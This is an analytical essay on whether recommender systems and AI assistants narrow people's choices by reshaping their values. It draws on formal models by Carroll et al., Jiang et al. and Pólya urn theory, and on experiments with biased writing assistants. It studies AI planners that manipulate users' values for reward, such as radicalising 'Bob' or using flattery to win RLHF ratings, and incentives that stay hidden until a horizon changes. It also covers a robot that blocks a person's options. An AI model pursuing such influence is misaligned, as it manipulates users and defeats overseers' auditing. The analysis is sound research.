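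The choices still narrow when people tire of some items. The oracle stops showing those items once interest in them falls behind interest in others, but it keeps showing items that people come to like more as they see them. A few of these self-reinforcing items among many are enough to cause the narrowing, as long as the oracle comes across them.

Degeneracy is also different from a loss of options. Under random recommendations, the user would eventually like about 25 items, dislike about 25 and feel neutral about the rest. If they always click on items they like and click on neutral ones half the time, their effective number of chosen items is about 71, compared with about 5 under the oracle.

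When Jiang and colleagues added a little random error to the oracle's knowledge, interests degenerated faster over 20,000 steps, because the errors sometimes brought up a faster-growing item from outside the top five. Larger errors slowed the process again. Perfect knowledge of present values is therefore not always the worst case, though it comes close.

The proposed remedy is a steady supply of new items. The recommender can cap how often it shows any one item only if the pool grows at least in proportion to the number of showings. Otherwise, the average number of showings per item rises without limit. In runs of 10,000 steps, slower growth was enough to stop degeneration under random recommendations and nearly enough under the upper confidence bound. Thompson sampling needed proportional growth, which here meant five new items at every step. Both oracles degenerated at every growth rate.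 Users start with only modest interest in new items, so a greedy oracle keeps showing old favourites that score higher. For a perfectly informed AI, then, new options help only if something also makes it recommend them. The remedy also suits video platforms, which gain new items constantly, better than careers or friendships, where new options appear less often.

### Values that drift back

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, write that without an AI, the biases that come from a person's surroundings "can be self-correcting". But they model these influences as a random walk, which has no tendency to return to its starting point. If they added such a tendency, the model would correct these biases, but it would also correct the AI's influence.

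Suppose a pull returns each value 1 per cent of the way to its baseline at every step. This is the linear model with k = −0.01 and b = 0.005s, the size of the nudge. If an option receives every nudge, the nudges raise its value to −b/k = 0.5s above its baseline and no higher, because there the pull exactly cancels the next nudge. The value gets halfway to that level in 69 steps. Without the pull, the nudges would add up to 50s over 10,000 steps. Random changes of up to s in either direction also move each value, but the pull typically limits their combined effect to about 4s.

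The earlier two-option calculation can show how strong the pull has to be. Let λ be the share of the distance to the baseline that a value covers in one step. With the nudge alone, the gap between the options settles at m = 0.005s/λ. Random changes give the gap a standard deviation of v = 0.58s/√λ. In the long run, the gap's average size is 0.80v without an AI and m + vφ(m/v)/Φ(m/v) with an AI that always recommends the leader, where φ and Φ again describe the standard bell curve.

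| Return to baseline per step | Nudge settles at | Average gap, no AI | Average gap, AI recommends the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5s | 4.6s | 4.8s |
| 0.1% | 5s | 15s | 17s |
| 0.01% | 50s | 46s | 70s |
| 0.001% | 500s | 146s | 502s |

When values are pulled back by 1 per cent per step, the AI widens the average gap by only 4 per cent, and the takeover disappears. Under the choice rule from the cooking example, with random changes of up to 0.2 points, the leading option gets 72 per cent of choices at the average gap, with or without the AI, compared with over 99 per cent when nothing pulled the values back. With a pull of 0.001 per cent, the AI more than triples the gap, and drift rarely overturns a lead. The pattern changes at a pull of roughly 0.0075 per cent.

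The pull per step also depends on how often the AI gives advice. A value that returns 1 per cent of the way each day returns that much between daily recommendations, but only about 0.01 per cent between videos if the person watches 100 a day. This moves the person from the first row of the table to the third, provided that the ratio between nudge and random change stays the same.

In *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021) examined a more abrupt kind of return. They modified Jiang and colleagues' model to make every item self-reinforcing, then asked whether noisy behaviour breaks the feedback loop. Both of their results assume that the set of recommended items has stopped changing.

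A user's interest still grows without limit when their clicks depend on that interest plus random noise that averages zero, because the average change in interest is still in the same direction. In simulations of 2,000 steps, more noise slowed the growth but never stopped it.

Forgetting helps by limiting how far interest can grow. At each step, with probability q, the user loses interest in an item and starts again from a fresh random level. If q is above zero, the expected interest stays below (1/q − 1) times the average of δ. That average is 0.005 in Khritankov and Pilkevich's runs, so one reset per 100 showings gives a limit of about 0.5, at which the user clicks 62 per cent of the time. With one reset per 1,000 showings, the limit is about 5, and the user clicks over 99 per cent of the time. A bounded interest can therefore be strong enough to crowd out everything else. The bound held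 for all four recommenders they tried, including two that kept changing the recommended items.

### Reinforcement that is weaker or stronger than proportional

Options might also survive without any pull to a baseline if each repetition adds less than the one before. Economists have studied this question for technologies. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) showed that when each technology improves as more people adopt it, chance events can lock an economy into one that is not necessarily efficient. His 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, presents the model behind this result, in which two types of adopter with different preferences arrive in random order.

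The same model can describe one person's evenings. Suppose that each evening, with equal chance, a person prefers either cooking or walking by 1 point. Each time they choose an activity, its value to them rises by 0.1 points. Once one activity is more than ten choices ahead, its added value outweighs the person's mood, and they choose it every evening from then on. This takes about 120 evenings on average, and chance decides which activity it is. If each choice lowers the activity's value by 0.1 points instead, the person switches to the neglected activity whenever the other gets too far ahead, so they keep doing both. Arthur adds that people can also keep choosing both options if the gains level off.

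Urn models turn this into a general rule. The original version, named after the mathematician George Pólya, involves drawing a ball from an urn at random and putting it back with another of the same colour, so a colour becomes more likely each time it comes up. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023) give a comprehensive account of such models in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*. The chance of choosing an option is proportional to F(k), a function of the number of times k it has come up before. The usual example is F(k) = k^β, where β sets the strength of the reinforcement. The middle column below applies the rule to four options, one of which has come up 40 times and the others 20 times each.

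| β | Chance that the leader comes up next | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | All options end up with equal shares |
| 1 | 40% | Shares settle at a random but lasting split |
| 2 | 57% | One option wins every time from some point on |

The most common option makes up 40 per cent of past choices. Its share shrinks when reinforcement is weak, because its chance of being chosen next is below 40 per cent, and grows when reinforcement is strong enough to raise that chance above 40 per cent.

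There is a single winner if and only if the sum 1/F(1) + 1/F(2) + 1/F(3) + … is finite. We can see why by giving each option a clock that rings after a random wait, which averages 1/F(k) when the option has come up k times. The order in which the clocks ring has the same probabilities as the order of choices in the urn. If the sum is finite, an option's waits shrink so fast that its clock rings infinitely often in a finite time. The option whose clock does this first gets all the remaining choices.

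Proportional reinforcement leaves a good deal of variety. With four options that start equal, the largest share averages 52 per cent and the effective number of options is typically about 3. When the number of options, A, is large, the largest share is approximately ln(A)/A (*Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns*, 2024), which is about 5 per cent for 100 options.

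This lasting split is fragile, though. Gottfried and Grosskinsky show that if one option is inherently even slightly more attractive than the others, proportional reinforcement sends its share towards 100 per cent. Weaker reinforcement also magnifies the advantage, but the other options keep some share. If one of four options is 10 per cent more attractive than the rest, its long-run share is 29 per cent when β is 0.5 and 46 per cent when β is 0.9. The approach to these shares can be extremely slow. With β = 0.9 and equally attractive options, the total number of choices must grow about 1,000-fold to halve an imbalance, so an early accident of taste might last for the rest of a person's life.

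Which case the cooking example falls into depends on how value grows with experience. If every choice adds the same amount of value, the example's choice rule makes F(k) grow exponentially, and a single winner is certain. If value grows as β times the logarithm of the number of choices, F(k) is k^β. Reinforcement is then proportional when each doubling of experience adds 0.69 points. If a doubling adds less, all four activities survive.

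But the rule assumes that only the chosen option gains value. A greedy AI always recommends the leading option, which gains value even on evenings when the person picks something else. If that value grows as 0.5 times the logarithm of the number of recommendations, then after 10,000 of them the leading option has 100 times the weight of each of the other three, and the person chooses it 97 per cent of the time. Without the AI, the person would have kept choosing among all four options at the same β. Diminishing gains therefore do not protect a person from such an AI unless the gains eventually stop or something brings the value back down.

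### Which pattern fits people

Gottfried and Grosskinsky note that feedback functions are hypothetical and barely measurable in real systems. Psychology offers evidence about the direction of the effect, at least over short periods. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) reviewed this evidence with recommenders in mind in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, and it supports effects in both directions.

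One reason to expect reinforcement is the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more the more often one encounters them. In one experiment, people repeatedly saw pictures of fictitious products with different proportions. Each exposure raised the attractiveness of those proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the rise was only 0.03 points. A review of three decades of research covered about 200 studies of the effect, but many experiments use material that is meaningless to the participants, such as Japanese characters shown to people who cannot read them.

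Other experiments found that enjoyment falls with repetition. People who looked at paintings for three 15-second intervals were about 12 points less happy with them on a 100-point scale. Happiness with a song fell by 15 points between 10 seconds and one minute into it. Students who stuck a sticker of their choice on an everyday object were 4.5 points less happy with it three days later.

The two effects are similar in size. A rise of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale is about 3 per cent of the range, and the loss for the paintings was about 4 per cent per viewing. The comparison is rough because one experiment measured how attractive a shape was and the other measured how happy a picture made people. No one could tell from such figures alone whether k is positive or negative for a given person and option.

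Research on habit shows that rewards make people repeat an action. But as Curmei and colleagues point out, this research is about behaviour, and concluding that preferences change requires a further assumption. Someone may cook every evening out of habit without valuing cooking any more than before. Their choices have narrowed, but not by the mechanism in the claim.

Choosing may change what people like, which psychologists call choice-induced preference change. In a typical experiment, people rate several things, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate them again. If the gap between the two ratings has widened, the choice seems to have made people like the chosen option more or the rejected one less. But the gap would widen somewhat even if preferences hadn't changed, because people rarely like two equally rated options exactly equally, and they tend to choose the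 one they already preferred. A comparison group that gives both ratings before choosing can separate the two explanations. If the effect is real and lasting, choices reinforce preferences even without an AI, and an AI would strengthen this effect whenever people follow its advice.

Curmei and colleagues turned the psychological effects into models and simulated them with several recommenders. In their exposure model, each recommendation moves a person's tastes a fixed fraction of the way towards the recommended item. Tastes stay bounded, but under a greedy recommender they converge on one item. A model based on reward and surprise produced cycles of enthusiasm and boredom instead. The main patterns were the same when the recommender had direct access to the user's preferences, so they came from how the user changes, not from the recommender's mistakes.

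They also added a return to baseline of 1 per cent per step, the same pull as in the calculation above. This biased the exposure effect but did not overwhelm it. The result differs from that calculation because the nudges differ in strength. If each recommendation moves tastes 10 per cent of the way to an item, as in their exposure runs, constantly recommending that item holds tastes 91 per cent of the way there. If each recommendation moves them 0.1 per cent of the way, they settle at 9 per cent. We therefore need to measure both how fast people return to their baseline and how strongly recommendations move them.

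Curmei and colleagues write that a model is unlikely to match real observations if people in it end up consuming a single type of content nearly all the time. The simulation by Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew fails this test as a description of today's users. Its warning about more influential future systems could still be right, but the failure suggests that the simulation leaves out something that currently keeps people's choices varied.

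Satiation is one obvious way values might respond to recommendations, and where it occurs, perfect knowledge can help preserve variety. If each evening of cooking makes another one less appealing for a while, a perfectly informed AI will notice and recommend something else. With four equally attractive activities, it would rotate among them and keep the effective number near 4. A less informed AI might keep recommending cooking after the person had tired of it. The same objective and the same exact knowledge can therefore lead to variety for one kind of person and a single choice for another.

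People probably combine the two patterns. Someone can tire of a dish within a week yet grow fonder of cooking over the years. An AI that closely follows this person's preferences would vary the dishes while nudging them towards cooking. Skills and surroundings can also reinforce a choice. A person who cooks every night gets better at it and buys better pans, while a friend they have stopped calling makes other plans. These changes do not fade as a mood does, and they are more like the technologies in Arthur's model than the paintings in the experiments.

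A more informative experiment would randomly assign which activity an assistant recommends, continue for months, and then stop the recommendations but keep measuring what people value. If values return 1 per cent of the way to their baseline each day, half the effect should be gone 69 days after the recommendations stop. If the effect remains or grows instead, the values are reinforcing themselves. Comparing the size of the initial shift with the size of the later return would show whether the AI's influence is likely to accumulate.

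## Checking what the AI is built to maximise

If people's values reinforce themselves, at least for some activities, an AI could narrow a person's choices in two ways. It could do so by accident, when it recommends what they like best and the recommendation happens to change what they like. It could also change what they like because doing so raises its own score. Mitelut and colleagues assume an AI without instrumental goals, which rules out the second. Whether an AI can meet that condition depends on its objective, and above all on whether values the AI has helped to shape count towards its score.

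### Two activities and three objectives

A person initially values activity A at 1.0 and activity B at 0.9. At each of 100 steps, an AI recommends one of them and the person does it. The AI's score for the step is the person's current value for that activity. That value then rises by 0.01 if the activity was A or by 0.03 if it was B, and neither value ever falls.

A myopic AI recommends A first, because 1.0 is more than 0.9. That raises A to 1.01, so the AI recommends A again and never switches to B. Its total score is 100 + 0.01 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 99) = 149.5.

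An AI that maximises the total over all 100 steps, and knows how its advice changes values, recommends B every time, for a total of 90 + 0.03 × 4,950 = 238.5. B scores less than A would have for the first five steps, and the running total overtakes that of the myopic AI only at the twelfth step. Mixing the activities would not help, because each recommendation makes the next one for the same activity worth more.

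A third AI judges everything by the person's starting values. It values A at 1.0 and B at 0.9 at every step, whatever happens later, so it recommends A throughout.

| What the AI maximises | Recommends | Total by the values at the time | Total by the starting values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next step | A | 149.5 | 100 |
| The sum over 100 steps | B | 238.5 | 90 |
| The sum by starting values | A | 149.5 | 100 |

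In every row the person ends up choosing one option while two are available. The reasons differ, as we can see by imagining the same AIs advising someone whose values never respond to advice. The myopic AI and the AI that serves the starting values would still recommend A. The long-range planner would switch from B to A, because its only reason for recommending B was the effect on the person. Only the planner gains by changing the person's values, and judged by their starting values, it makes the worse choice at every step.

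Looking 12 steps ahead is enough for the planner to choose B. If it has no limit on how far ahead it plans but gives later steps less weight, it still chooses B as long as each step counts for more than five sixths as much as the one before.

### Control incentives and side effects

Researchers can formally tell these cases apart using causal influence diagrams. These are graphs of decision problems in which arrows show causes and special nodes mark the agent's decisions and the quantity it maximises. Carroll et al. summarise a definition that Everitt and colleagues based on such diagrams in 2021. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a person's values if it could get a different score from its best policy's score were it also able to set those values independently. This requires a causal path from the agent's decision, through the person's values, to the score.

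The planner has such an incentive. If it keeps recommending B while something holds the person's values where they started, its score drops from 238.5 to 90. The myopic AI has none, because its score at each step depends on a value the person already holds when the recommendation arrives. The third AI has none either, since the starting values are in the past. (The original definition covers a single decision. For the planner, the whole sequence of 100 recommendations serves as that decision.)

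An AI can have a control incentive without showing it in its behaviour. A planner with a horizon of 10 steps recommends A, as the myopic AI does, because A scores 10.45 and B scores 10.35. But 0.45 of A's score comes from growth in A's value, and by the formal definition the planner has an incentive to control that value. If its horizon is extended to 12 steps, it recommends B instead. An auditor who checked only its recommendations would have found nothing wrong before the switch.

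Carroll et al. use a broader notion. They use "natural evolution" to mean the course a person's values would take if the AI did nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy changes that course. This definition deliberately includes side effects. Their example is an AI whose objective is to act as randomly as possible. If random actions happen to change people, every optimal policy changes them, although the AI gains nothing from the change.

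To apply this to A and B, suppose that without advice the person does each activity half the time and their values don't change. Saying nothing then scores 0.95 per step at first, less than the 1.0 for recommending A. All three AIs have an influence incentive, but only the planner has a control incentive. If the person instead chose A every time without advice, saying nothing would score as well as recommending A, and a myopic AI would have no reason to prefer either.

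Strictly, then, the claim is that an objective can create an influence incentive without a control incentive. The example of activities A and B shows that this claim is coherent. The claim also matters for a common approach to safety, designing AIs that cannot gain by changing people. As Carroll et al. explain, that approach assumes that accidental influence is usually milder than deliberate influence. Farquhar and colleagues formalised the assumption in 2022 as a property called stability, and their simulated recommender system lacked it. The person with activities A and B lacks it too, since a myopic AI with no interest in their values still doubles one of those values.

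### When the judge changes along with the values

An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function, so it cannot express a disagreement between a person's earlier and later selves. Carroll et al. extend it to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world.
- Θ, the person's possible states of mind. Each state of mind θ covers whatever affects their judgement, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.
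- A, the AI's actions.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads from world state s and state of mind θ to s′ and θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward that a person in state of mind θ gives to a step from s to s′ through action a. There is one such function for each θ.

The last part, R_θ, is the most important. It can score any step, including one that takes place when the person is in a different state of mind, so we can ask what someone thinks today about how an AI would treat them after they had changed. An objective is a rule U(ξ) that scores a whole history ξ of world states, states of mind and actions. Choosing U means choosing whose judgement counts. If no policy is optimal under every state of mind the person could reach, the problem is "normatively ambiguous".

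The obvious way to treat the person's state of mind as one more feature of the world, and so keep a single reward function, is to judge each step by their state of mind at that step. This may seem simpler, but it favours their views at that step over their earlier views, which it ignores.

In the paper's main example, Bob doesn't believe in conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob gives −100 to a step with conspiracy content and 10 to a step without it. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives 100 to a step with the content and −100 to a step without it. Suppose the AI maximises the total of the rewards Bob gives at each step. Showing him the content earns −100 the first time and 100 each time after that. Over two steps this adds up to 0, compared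 with 20 for doing nothing. Over three steps it adds up to 100, compared with 30, so the AI makes him a conspiracy theorist.

The totals over 30 steps show how much depends on the judge.

| Who judges | AI does nothing | AI always shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob, throughout | 300 | −3,000 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob, throughout | −3,000 | 3,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 300 | 2,800 |

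The AI knows Bob's values exactly at every step, and by the end he really is satisfied. But it has an instrumental goal, since it accepts the first −100 only because of what Bob will become.

Scoring by the values a person holds at the moment can lead an AI to act against the preferences of every version of that person. In another example from the same paper, a person in their original state of mind gives a step 5 if the AI does nothing and 0 if it influences them. In the influenced state, they give 25 and 20 respectively. Both versions prefer that the AI do nothing, by the same margin. The AI still influences them at every step but the last, because the influenced person gives everything higher scores. Adding up the scores assumes that both versions use the same scale, and in this example the AI's incentive to influence the person comes entirely from that assumption.

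### How far ahead the AI plans

Carroll et al. prove that this problem is fairly general. Their two-reward theorem concerns a person who starts in state of mind θ₀ and can move to θ₁ only if the AI takes a particular influencing action in a state it is able to reach. There is no way back, the number of possible states is finite and nothing is random. Let r̄ be the long-run average reward per step, judged by the person's values at the time. Suppose that some policy π satisfies

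r̄(π after influence) − max r̄(π₀ without influence) > ε

for a positive ε, where the maximum covers all policies π₀ that never change the person. Then for a long enough planning horizon, every optimal policy changes the person.

The proof works because reaching θ₁ takes a fixed number of steps, so any reward lost along the way does not affect the long-run average. After the change, the influencing policy gains on each alternative by more than ε per step on average, so it eventually overtakes them all. If conspiracy content changed Bob permanently, the average reward would be 100 with influence and 10 without. Influence would yield 110 less than doing nothing in the first step and 90 more in each later step, so its total would be higher from the third step onwards.

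The theorem implies an incentive to change people's values only if the new values are easier to satisfy and so give a higher average reward. It also adds up rewards without discounting. If an AI gives later steps little weight, the initial loss of reward may outweigh the later gains. Discounting is weak protection in Bob's case, where influence increases the total discounted reward whenever each step counts for more than 55 per cent as much as the one before.

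Carroll and his co-authors construct a case in which the benefit of influence wears off. Influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then gains 9 points, then one point less at each later step, while doing nothing gains 1 point per step. Influence is optimal only for planning horizons of 6 to 15 steps. An AI that plans far enough ahead may therefore leave people alone if they would tire of what it taught them to like.

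Shortening the horizon removes the planner's reason to change people but can expose them to other kinds of influence. In the clickbait example, a misleading headline scores higher than ordinary news at first but leaves the reader disillusioned with later recommendations. A myopic AI shows clickbait to every reader who still trusts it, while a planner waits until the last step, when there is no future trust to lose. The disillusionment is a side effect that never helps the AI. According to Carroll et al., avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. But a longer horizon may also let a recommender find ways to make its product addictive, which a system that looks only one step ahead could not plan.

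Telling whether a system is myopic is also harder than it looks. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, but it chose the one it predicted would keep the person watching longest in that session. Carroll and his co-authors show that if engineers repeatedly deploy such a system, collect data on its results and retrain it, its choices approach those of a long-range planner, as long as its predictions are accurate and the environment is stable. In the case of A and B, designers could truthfully say that their system picks only the next activity. But if it makes each pick by predicting total enjoyment over the remaining steps, it would learn to recommend B, provided its data included enough long runs of B.

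### Eight answers to the question of whose values count

Carroll et al. compare eight objectives. The last column of the table below applies each one to activities A and B over 100 steps, a case not in their paper. As before, a person without advice does each activity half the time.

| Objective | Whose values count | Does it reward influence? | Options chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Yes, if the new values score higher | B only |
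| Final reward | The person's after the last step, applied to every step | Yes, and earlier objections count for nothing | B only |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Not for its own sake, but influence can be a means | A only |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each step without the AI | As for initial reward | A only |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, if the AI leaves their course unchanged | No, it forbids influence | A and B equally |
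| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Not through later rewards, but side effects remain | A only |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | As for initial reward | Whichever that set ranks higher |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to hold | Only if no set judges the result worse than having no AI | A and B equally |

ParetoUD stands for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability. It requires a policy to do at least as well as inaction under all the reachable values. Among these policies, the AI picks one for which no alternative does better under some of those values without doing worse under others. If the AI recommended either A or B more often, a person who had come to prefer the other option would rate the result below having no AI. The AI can therefore only stay silent or recommend the two equally often.

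Six of the eight objectives leave the person with a single chosen activity, and the narrowing occurs with both myopic AIs and planners. The other two preserve both activities, but only by doing no better than saying nothing, which fits what Carroll and his co-authors found in most of their own examples. Even ParetoUD does not protect variety for its own sake. In their example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. All of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may push Taylor into either career.

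Two of the paper's examples show that an objective based on a person's starting values isn't the safest way to keep instrumental goals out. In one, adapted from a case by the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, though it would not make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates it, and his reward, judged by his values at the time, is −10 at every step. The AI carries on because the original Derek would have approved. The change in his values is a by-product of giving him what he wanted.

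The second example involves a real instrumental goal. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI that serves his starting values can make him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two, which scores 0 by his original values, up from −1, but −5 by his new, anxious ones. The AI changes what he wants because his wants determine how much he drinks.

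This matters for A and B, where the person did whatever the AI recommended. Real people sometimes ignore advice and follow their own values. An AI that plans ahead to serve the person's starting values would then have a reason to make A more attractive, so that the person chose it more often without being asked. The third AI lacked a control incentive only because the person always obeyed. When people act on their values and the AI plans ahead, its plans still take the person's later values into account, even if it judges outcomes by the starting values.

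An AI can sometimes influence a person's values by removing options. One example uses a kitchen game based on *Overcooked*, in which a person and a robot fetch onions and plates to make soup, and the person comes to like whichever job they do. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so someone who enjoys delivering onions gets more enjoyment per soup. A robot that maximises real-time reward may therefore block the plates until the person gives in, starts delivering onions and comes to like it. A robot that serves the initial values of someone who likes plates may stop them from ever delivering an onion, even when delivering one would help the team, in case they develop a taste for it. Both robots prevent the person from doing something they could otherwise have done.

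Whether myopia protects Bob can depend on when he judges the AI's action. If he judges a single step after it has happened, showing him conspiracy content scores 100 and doing nothing scores 10, so an AI that looks only one step ahead will use the content to change his views straight away. Carroll et al. compare this to the standard way of training language models on human feedback. People compare answers after reading them, so flattery or hidden faults can raise an answer's rating. On other assumptions, the same training resembles myopic reward. Carroll et al. place recommenders trained by reinforcement learning closest to real-time reward, and systems that learn a person's values once and then optimise them closest to initial reward.

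An intent-aligned AI is usually described as one that aims at what the person intends or would approve of. This description doesn't specify whether the AI should go by the person's views before or after it gives advice. The person's intentions come before the advice, but their approval may come afterwards, when the advice has already influenced them.

### From a side effect to a strategy

Mitelut and colleagues define an intent-aligned AI as one that chooses the action a with the highest expected value of H(a), a human's evaluation of that action, given the person's intent I. Their formula doesn't specify when the evaluation takes place. They remark that H usually comes from examples collected in advance, which resembles initial or privileged reward, but that a person could also evaluate each action live. If the live evaluation comes before the action has had its effect, the formula amounts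 to myopic reward. If it comes after, the formula amounts to a one-step version of final reward, which is the only one of these that gives the AI a direct reason to change the person.

In the simulation, the main version of the AI recommends the action with the highest current value, so it maximises myopic reward. The version with fixed knowledge recommends the action that was best at the start, so it maximises initial reward without planning. Neither objective rewards changing human values, so the narrowing is a side effect in both versions.

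These runs do not support the conclusion Mitelut and colleagues draw from them, that intent-aligned AIs will end up removing every option from a person's surroundings except the one the person is most likely to approve. The simulated AI can neither remove an action nor compare long-term strategies. The conclusion is nearly right on a weaker reading, in which a strategy is any policy that is best under the objective. If the best policy always narrows what the person chooses, then the AI does converge on narrowing, which is an influence incentive in the broad sense.

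Elsewhere in the preprint, though, they clearly have planning in mind. They expect AIs faced with complex human problems to discover that simplifying people's future goals is easier than solving the problems, and they predict that such systems will optimise for human predictability. A system that simplifies people to make its own task easier has an instrumental goal. The comparison of A and B suggests that this could happen, since the planner gives up early reward to make the person more rewarding to serve later. But an AI that foresees how its advice changes values, and whose score depends on those later values, has a reason to change them, so it no longer meets the condition of having no instrumental goals.

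Mitelut and his co-authors can therefore claim that an AI with no instrumental goals narrows human choices as a side effect, or that an AI with such a goal narrows them as a strategy, but not that an AI with no instrumental goals plans to narrow them. The narrowing is a side effect only if the AI's objective ignores how its advice changes people's values and, through them, its later reward. An AI could understand this effect fully and still not act on it, just as a myopic AI would keep recommending A even if it knew B would grow faster.

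The argument about simplicity has another gap. Simpler people are the easiest solution only if complexity makes the AI's task harder, such as by requiring more computing time or raising the risk of disapproval. The simulated AI has no such difficulty, because it compares four numbers at every step, however varied the person's choices are.

### If the AI knows that people want options

The main objection to the claim is that an AI with complete knowledge of human values would know that people want options. This objection was raised in the comments on the online summary by Mitelut and colleagues. The reply was that agency must still be given priority, probably from outside ordinary optimisation, and that human values are flexible, with no hard biological limit on how far they can shrink.

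Part of the disagreement comes from treating knowledge of human values as one thing. An AI could know how much a person values each option now, how much they value having a choice, and how its advice will change either of these. Activities A and B let us test each kind of knowledge separately. Suppose the person gets an extra 0.2 whenever they switch activities, and the AI counts this in full.

| Objective | Without a wish for variety | With a wish worth 0.2 per switch |
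|---|---|---|
| Next step only | A every time | Alternates for about 30 steps, then B every time |
| Sum over 100 steps | B every time | B every time |
| Sum by starting values | A every time | Alternates throughout |

The myopic AI knows about the wish and acts on it by alternating, because the bonus for switching outweighs the small difference in value between the activities. But alternating raises B's value faster than A's. After 15 rounds, B is worth 1.35 and A 1.15, and the bonus barely covers the difference. Soon afterwards the AI recommends B twice in a row, which raises B's value further, and the person never does A again. A stronger wish delays this. With a bonus of 0.4, the alternation lasts about 50 steps. For it to last all 100, the bonus must be about 0.9, as much as B was worth at the start.

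Knowing that the person wants variety doesn't change the planner's advice. Alternating would score 163.8, including bonuses, while B alone scores 238.5. The planner knows how its advice will change the person, and it uses that knowledge to create a taste for B strong enough to outweigh their wish for variety.

The objection holds for an AI that serves the starting values. By those values, alternating is worth 114.8 and A alone is worth 100, and no later change can alter the comparison. Even a wish worth 0.06 per switch would be enough to make alternating better. But this AI will also hold people to wishes they have outgrown, as Derek and Charlie illustrate.

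The objection is right that an AI which knows about the wish for options can preserve them without a separate rule. But this knowledge does not guarantee that it will, as the reply points out, because a value that keeps growing eventually outweighs a wish of fixed strength. If boredom or old habits kept B from ever rising more than 0.2 above A, the myopic AI would keep alternating indefinitely, so the outcome again depends on whether people's values keep growing or drift back. Giving agency priority, as the reply proposes, means adding a term to the objective that growing values cannot outweigh. Objectives that reward human power are one way to attempt this.

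The reply's point about flexible values raises a further problem, because advice might change the person's wish for variety. Whether a planner scores more by strengthening or weakening that wish depends on a seemingly trivial detail of how the wish is scored. If the person gains 0.2 from each switch, a planner that recommends switches scores more when the wish is stronger. If the person instead loses 0.2 from each repetition, a planner that recommends B every time scores more when the wish is weaker. The two versions rank all policies identically while the wish is constant, but favour opposite changes to it once the AI can change it. Observing the person's choices beforehand could not have shown which version was correct.

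Some people would also object to an AI changing their values at all, and an AI with complete knowledge would know this. Carroll et al. acknowledge that their framework can express such a preference only indirectly, as it does with natural Bob's −100. But conspiracy-theorist Bob does not share the preference, so an AI that knows about it must still choose which Bob to serve.

Carroll and his co-authors assume throughout that the AI knows all of a person's possible values and how they change. Their eight objectives still fail, which they take as evidence that the difficulty does not come from ignorance. In one example, Diana is lying tired on the sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she gives the nudge a reward of −100, but once she has energy she gives it 100 and wants the AI to nudge her in future even when she is tired. Her rewards are the same as Bob's, and the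 AI's actions change her in the same way. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on the rewards and how they change can treat the two differently. The rule would also need some account of which changes in a person's values are legitimate.

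## Looking for the effect in systems people use

Unlike the AIs in the previous section, no deployed system knows exactly what a person values. A chatbot infers what its user wants from a few messages, and a video platform infers it from clicks, so neither can show what a perfectly informed AI would do. But studies of their users can show whether advice changes what people think and value, how long the change lasts, and whether people who use AI choose among fewer things. If advice had no lasting effect on anyone, small increases in value could not accumulate, however much the AI knew.

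Most of these studies measure opinions, which are easier to record than values or choices. Many also measure how alike people become, which is different from how many options each person uses, so growing similarity is not evidence that any individual has fewer choices. Suppose one person divides their evenings between cooking and reading, and another between walking and calling a friend. An assistant introduces each of them to the other's activities, and both now do all four equally often. Each person's effective number of chosen options has risen from 2 to 4, yet their habits have become identical. If the assistant had instead reinforced each person's favourite, each would have ended up with one activity, and the two would have remained as different as before.

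### Writing with a biased assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that people with the assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, people with the assistant were also more likely to favor the side it argued for.

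In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published two further experiments with 2,582 participants in total. The abstract, reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, reports that people's attitudes again moved towards the AI's position. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* puts the shift at nearly half a point on a five-point scale, or about 12 per cent of the scale's range. In the second experiment, the researchers had recorded participants' attitudes weeks earlier, so they could measure how much each person changed.

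The shift also appeared in people who accepted none of the suggestions, so reading a suggestion may be enough to cause it. Similarly, in the simulation by Mitelut and colleagues, a recommendation raises the value of an action even when the person does something else.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a subtler effect. Writers accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had selected which ideas they considered. The result could therefore lean toward the assistant's views without anyone changing their mind. In this report's terms, the assistant narrowed the offered options without changing the available ones. The study does not strictly establish causation, and its assistant was deliberately opinionated, so a neutral one might have much less influence.

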